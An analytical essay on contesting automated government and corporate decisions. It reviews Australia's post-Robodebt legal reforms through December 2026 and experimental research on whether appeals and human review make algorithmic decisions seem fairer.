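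None of this helps a person who never appeals. In a 2024 paper, *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Naveena Karusala and colleagues studied how people pursue land ownership claims in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People faced serious barriers to using their rights and often depended on lawyers or NGO workers for help. The researchers conclude that agencies should take on more of the burden by preventing wrongful denials and making challenges easier.

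Many people who received Robodebt notices never contested them, and the scheme's demand for old payslips would have deterred anyone who was ill, had moved house or had worked for several employers. The royal commission therefore recommended that the government consider the role of community legal centres when funding them, and that Centrelink explore ways to make it easier for advocates to contact it, perhaps through a dedicated phone line. The 2019 table covers who may contest a decision but not who will help them.

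### Australian law up to December 2026

The Australian government accepted the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. More than three years later, the changes to review have gone further than the rules on automation:

| Measure | Question from the 2019 paper | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Review Tribunal | What outside review is available? | Operating since October 2024 |
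| Consultation on automated decisions | Potentially all of them | Closed in January 2025 |
| Government framework | Depends on its content | Announced in July 2026, not yet law |
| Kate Chaney's bill | How will people hear of a decision, what reasons will they get, and can a human change it? | Before Parliament since 7 September 2026 |
| Disclosure in privacy policies | How will people learn that a computer is involved? | Becomes compulsory on 10 December 2026 |

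The new tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal under a 2024 Act. Robbie (2026) reports in *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings* that a law passed in February 2026 lets it decide more cases without a hearing. That may shorten the wait, but it could disadvantage people who struggle to explain a problem in writing. Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected systemic harm.

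Aged care makes even the first half of that verdict seem too generous. In November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a tool that sets an older person's funding level from information collected by a human assessor. The assessor couldn't override the result. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney explains that reviewers couldn't override it either. They could only reassess the person and put the answers back into the tool. She describes a similar limit on the tribunal under the planned system for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people.

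The 2019 paper asked whether an algorithmic review would "simply result in the same decision". Here it does, unless the assessor recorded something wrongly or the person's condition has changed. Even a human reviewer or an independent tribunal cannot replace the decision, and the power to do so is what makes merits review valuable. By July 2026 people had made 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The government later allowed a correction where a result is "clearly incorrect", which Chaney considers too narrow.

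The NDIS legislation addresses the central problem in *Pintarich*, the lack of a human mind behind an automated decision. iTnews reported in July that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including those in which the law calls for a discretion or a state of mind. Parliament can settle whether there is a decision by declaring that a computer can make one, but this doesn't make the decision any easier to challenge, and the former human rights commissioner Ed Santow warned that review would become harder. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August.

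In July the government also asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The stated aim is "fair, accurate and transparent" decision-making, which leaves almost all the questions in the 2019 paper open. The Attorney-General's Department had finished a public consultation on the subject eighteen months earlier.

Chaney's bill is more specific. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before automating, tell people about automated decisions and explain them. A human would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman would gain powers of review and audit. The bill would therefore answer several of the 2019 questions and also add the audits that Lyons, Velloso and Miller wanted. But OPAX records no progress since Chaney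 introduced it, and Parliament has dropped four of her five other bills listed there. Its best chance of having an effect may be as a source of ideas for the government's framework.

Before drafting the bill, Chaney surveyed 761 people in her electorate. Nearly 85% wanted a meaningful explanation of an automated decision, and nearly 65% wanted the government to publish details of how each system works. The respondents weren't a representative sample of Australians, but the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed also wanted reasons before technical detail.

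The disclosure duty is modest but applies to companies as well as government agencies. An organisation covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are. This is overdue in government, where, according to iTnews, only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

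A general statement in a privacy policy still falls well short of the notice the 2019 paper describes. The woman with the mistyped income won't learn from it that her claim failed because of the figure 52,000, and it gives her no right to a review. LSJ (2026) reports that, in June 2026, lawyers contributing to a submission on the regulator's guidance asked for organisations to tell people clearly whether they can have a decision reviewed, how long they have to ask and what to do next.

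## Does the design of an appeal process change how fair a decision seems?

Even if the law gave everyone a right to a review, companies and agencies would still have to choose what kind to offer. The 2020 paper is about why that choice matters to the person asking for the review.

Lyons and colleagues base their argument on research into procedural justice, which studies how fair people find the process behind a decision, as distinct from its outcome. People find the process fairer if they have a legitimate way to contest the decision. This can make the outcome seem fairer too, and can affect whether they accept or fight the decision and what they think of the organisation that made it.

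A good appeals process may attract as few appeals as a bad one, because people who trust the process are more willing to accept a refusal.

Lyons and colleagues also argue that the form of an appeal process matters, not only its existence. They note that people think an appeal is less fair if the original decision maker hears it, and that the social media users in West's survey were unhappy with appeals that came without instructions, replies or human contact.

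### The research behind the argument

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker founded the field with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book of experiments on ways of settling disputes. People were more satisfied with a verdict, even one that went against them, if they had controlled how their side presented its case. But these experiments were mainly about the original hearing. Someone appealing an algorithm's refusal had no say in the original decision, so the finding may not fully apply to them.

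The point about a fresh decision maker comes from a 1980 chapter by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* Leventhal proposed several standards by which people judge a procedure, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and "correctability", meaning that there is some way to change a bad decision. The chapter is mostly theory, so it gives a reason to expect that people prefer a new reviewer but doesn't measure how much they do.

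Only one of the studies behind this part of the argument tested an algorithm. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had groups in a laboratory use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. The researchers explained the algorithm's standard of fairness, then showed how the inputs led to the result, and finally let the group change the division. Explaining the standard did not make the result seem fairer, and showing how the algorithm reached it had mixed effects. Being able to change the division, which the researchers called "outcome control", improved perceived fairness.

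Lyons and colleagues describe outcome control as the ability to correct or appeal a decision, but correcting and appealing are different. Lee's groups could talk to each other and correct the result themselves, without persuading anyone outside the group. A rejected borrower has to ask the lender, which may say no. The experiment is good evidence that people like having power over an outcome, but weaker evidence that they like being allowed to ask for a new one.

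### Too many possible appeals

The 2020 paper identifies two obstacles for designers, the first of which is opacity. People need some information to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds, but the method may be too complex to follow, or the company may keep it secret. Lyons and colleagues contrast this with human decisions, where a person can usually ask for an explanation. In high-stakes cases, officials often have to record their reasons while they decide, which makes it harder to invent better ones afterwards.

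The other obstacle is the number of options, which include a complaints office, an internal review, a tribunal and a court. Courts could not cope with appeals against decisions that software makes in bulk. If just one in twenty people had challenged their Robodebt notices, that would have been 1,000 cases a week. Slow and expensive procedures also seem less fair. An organisation could instead let people contest a decision through an interface to the AI system. This would be cheap, but Lyons and colleagues worried that people might find it unfamiliar and impersonal.

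Lyons, Velloso and Miller proposed to start by finding out what people want, and their 2021 study of submissions on Australia's AI principles was the first step. They found that most submissions proposed the same processes for contesting an algorithm's decision as for contesting a human's. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability rules for both kinds of decision. The college of radiologists wanted patients to keep using the existing bodies for medical complaints. Deakin University was unusual in suggesting that challenges to an algorithm's design might require new institutions.

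Lyons and colleagues accepted that the existing processes favoured in the submissions might be the best ones, but they were not convinced. Those processes developed to catch human errors, and the people who wrote the submissions may have chosen them out of familiarity or because they couldn't imagine alternatives. The researchers also suspected some "humanity-fetishism", a belief that human decision makers are special, since only a few submissions mentioned that human reviewers can be biased, slow and expensive.

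They also asked what a human reviewer would do. Checking the input data is fairly simple, but making a new decision is harder because the reviewer needs a rule to follow. If the algorithm learned its rule from past cases, there may be no written version.

I think their doubt is justified, and the source of the submissions adds to it. The aim of the 2020 paper was to understand the needs of decision subjects, but most of the submissions came from academics and the private sector, including some organisations that would run the appeals.

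### What kind of review do people prefer?

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues next asked individuals to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options differed in who did the review, how the reviewer conducted it and how long it took. The study was a conjoint experiment, which varies such features at random to show how much each one affects the choice.

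People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a separate survey, respondents rated human review with participation as the fairest process. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that the rejected borrowers in the 2022 experiment cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who the reviewer was. A lender that offers slow human review with no chance to take part would therefore be providing only the least important of the three features.

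The same features help to separate the kinds of review in Australian law:

| | Internal merits review | Tribunal | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Someone at the same agency | A tribunal member | A judge |
| Independent of the agency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contact with the reviewer | Often only in writing | Often a hearing | A hearing, usually through a lawyer |
| Fresh decision | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
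| Cost to the person | Usually none | Usually low | High |

A tribunal comes closest to what people in the 2022 experiment wanted, but it can be slow. Australia's new power to decide more tribunal cases without a hearing gives people a quicker answer but less chance to take part, and participants in the experiment valued both.

In their 2023 study, Lyons, Miller and Velloso tried to explain why people prefer human reviewers. They theorised that people want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable outcome, and that people expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. Participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives did prefer human review more strongly. Participants also valued interaction with the reviewer, partly to influence the result and partly to make sure the reviewer understood them.

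This makes the preference harder for designers to use as a guide. The woman with the mistyped income needs a reviewer she can influence, because her payslip proves her right. But a reviewer who is easy to influence may also give way to someone who is merely persistent or well spoken, and turn down someone who struggles to argue their case.

### Does having an appeal help at all?

These experiments compare one kind of review with another. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, by Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020), tests whether an appeal is better than none. Their large online experiment compared several ways of appealing unfavourable content moderation decisions with a version that had no appeal. Participants judged how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved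 these perceptions compared with having no appeal.

This result is the most awkward for the 2020 paper because it goes against the first step of its argument. Participants' appeals suggest a reason. Many people disputed the particular decision, but some objected to content moderation itself, to the use of automation, or to inconsistency across the platform, and an appeal about one post can't resolve those broader objections.

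Appeals may still have an effect that this experiment missed. It also tested particular designs in a setting where many people already distrust the company. In another experiment, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether it included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Being able to contest the decision did make the procedure seem fairer, but they found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect.

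Together, the two experiments suggest that an appeal can make a decision seem fairer but does not reliably do so. This weakens the general claim in the 2020 paper. The narrower claim that the design matters could still be true, although Vaccaro and colleagues tried several designs and none made the decision seem fairer.

### What job seekers chose

In the largest and most recent of these experiments, Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of AI hiring systems each. Job seekers had to choose which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in six ways, including how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30% of the time). The appeal was a second review by a human after a rejection.

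| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
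| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers chose systems with an appeal about 58% of the time and systems without one about 42%, a difference of 15.6 points. When the two arrangements in which a human decides are combined, human involvement increased how often they chose a system by 27.2 points. This effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds.

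The audit came last. An audit might protect more people than an appeal does, as the 2019 paper suggested, but a rejected applicant can't use it to have their application reconsidered.

The researchers mainly wanted to know why people value an appeal. One theory is that people want an appeal to correct mistakes. Out of 100 qualified applicants, the system wrongly rejects 10 at the lowest error rate and 30 at the highest, so a perfect appeal could correct three times as many rejections at the highest rate. If job seekers valued an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it could fix, its effect would also triple, from roughly 8 points to 23.

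The effect rose by only 0.1 of a point. To avoid mistaking a weak test for evidence of no change, the researchers had decided beforehand to treat any change smaller than 5 points as negligible. That is a generous limit for an effect of 15.6 points, but the 90% confidence interval was well inside it, running from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 2.2.

The value of the audit and of the option to ask for a human from the start also stayed within the limit. The value of human involvement did not. It fell from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That fall was not significant under a different statistical model, so it may mean little.

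Another comparison counts against the theory. Job seekers slightly preferred a human who decides after AI suggestions to one who decides after AI screening. Only the first human sees the applications that the AI would reject and could accept them anyway. Yet this preference didn't grow with the error rate either.

Wang and colleagues think the pattern fits the idea that people value procedures partly because they show respect, but acknowledge that the experiment can't establish this. Job seekers might doubt that an appeal works in a system that makes so many mistakes, or they might take the option to appeal as a sign that the system performs better than its stated error rate suggests.

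I can think of two more explanations. People might have preferred the system with more good features listed, without considering how the features work together. Or they might want an appeal because it gives them another chance at the job, whether or not the first rejection was a mistake. The second would fit the 2023 study, in which people seemed to want a reviewer they could influence. It would also mean that people value appeals for a practical reason, though not the one the experiment tested.

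The large effect of human involvement seems to conflict with the loan experiment, where human oversight made no detectable difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because humans made the decision in their study but only supervised it in the loan scenario. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the decision maker's profile also affected how fair people thought a decision was, because it changed how able and honest the decision maker seemed.

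### Choosing an appeal and going through one

The surveys probably overstate how much people would value a slow or difficult appeal, because respondents don't have to go through one. Wang and colleagues told job seekers that a second review was available, but not how long it would take, how much work it involved or how often it succeeded. A person with a real rejection has to find the form, write the argument and wait, and may have rent to pay in the meantime.

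Comparing two systems side by side also draws attention to their differences. Someone who applies for a real job usually sees one system, may never notice that it has no appeal, and can't always choose another. In the hiring study, 7.8% of job seekers doubted that employers had the right to use AI in this way but still intended to apply to employers that did. An employer that looked only at its number of applicants would miss their objection.

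The bias could be in the opposite direction for people who have just received an unfavourable decision. Wang and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld, which found that fair procedures matter most to people with unfavourable outcomes. Job seekers in the experiment saw a rate of wrongful rejection but were not rejected themselves. Real applicants might care more about an appeal after a refusal than they expected to beforehand. Researchers would need to follow people through actual appeals, including unsuccessful ones, to find out.

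Even then, they would be measuring whether people feel fairly treated, which an appeal can achieve without correcting anything. Older experiments that Wang and colleagues describe found that people felt better about a decision when they had a chance to speak, even if it was too late to change the result. An organisation that only wanted higher satisfaction scores could hear people politely and then confirm every decision.

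Human involvement can make decisions worse. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich, who could get recommendations from an algorithm or from another person. Letting participants adjust the recommendations made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but the adjustments lowered the quality of the final decisions. Participants were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, which is when a human check should help most.

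These students were adjusting advice before a decision, not hearing appeals, and a reviewer may have information they lacked, such as a payslip. But the experiment is still a good reason to test reviewers as well as survey the people who appeal. An organisation could give its reviewers old cases with known answers, including some that were wrongly decided, and count how many mistakes they correct and how many correct decisions they overturn.
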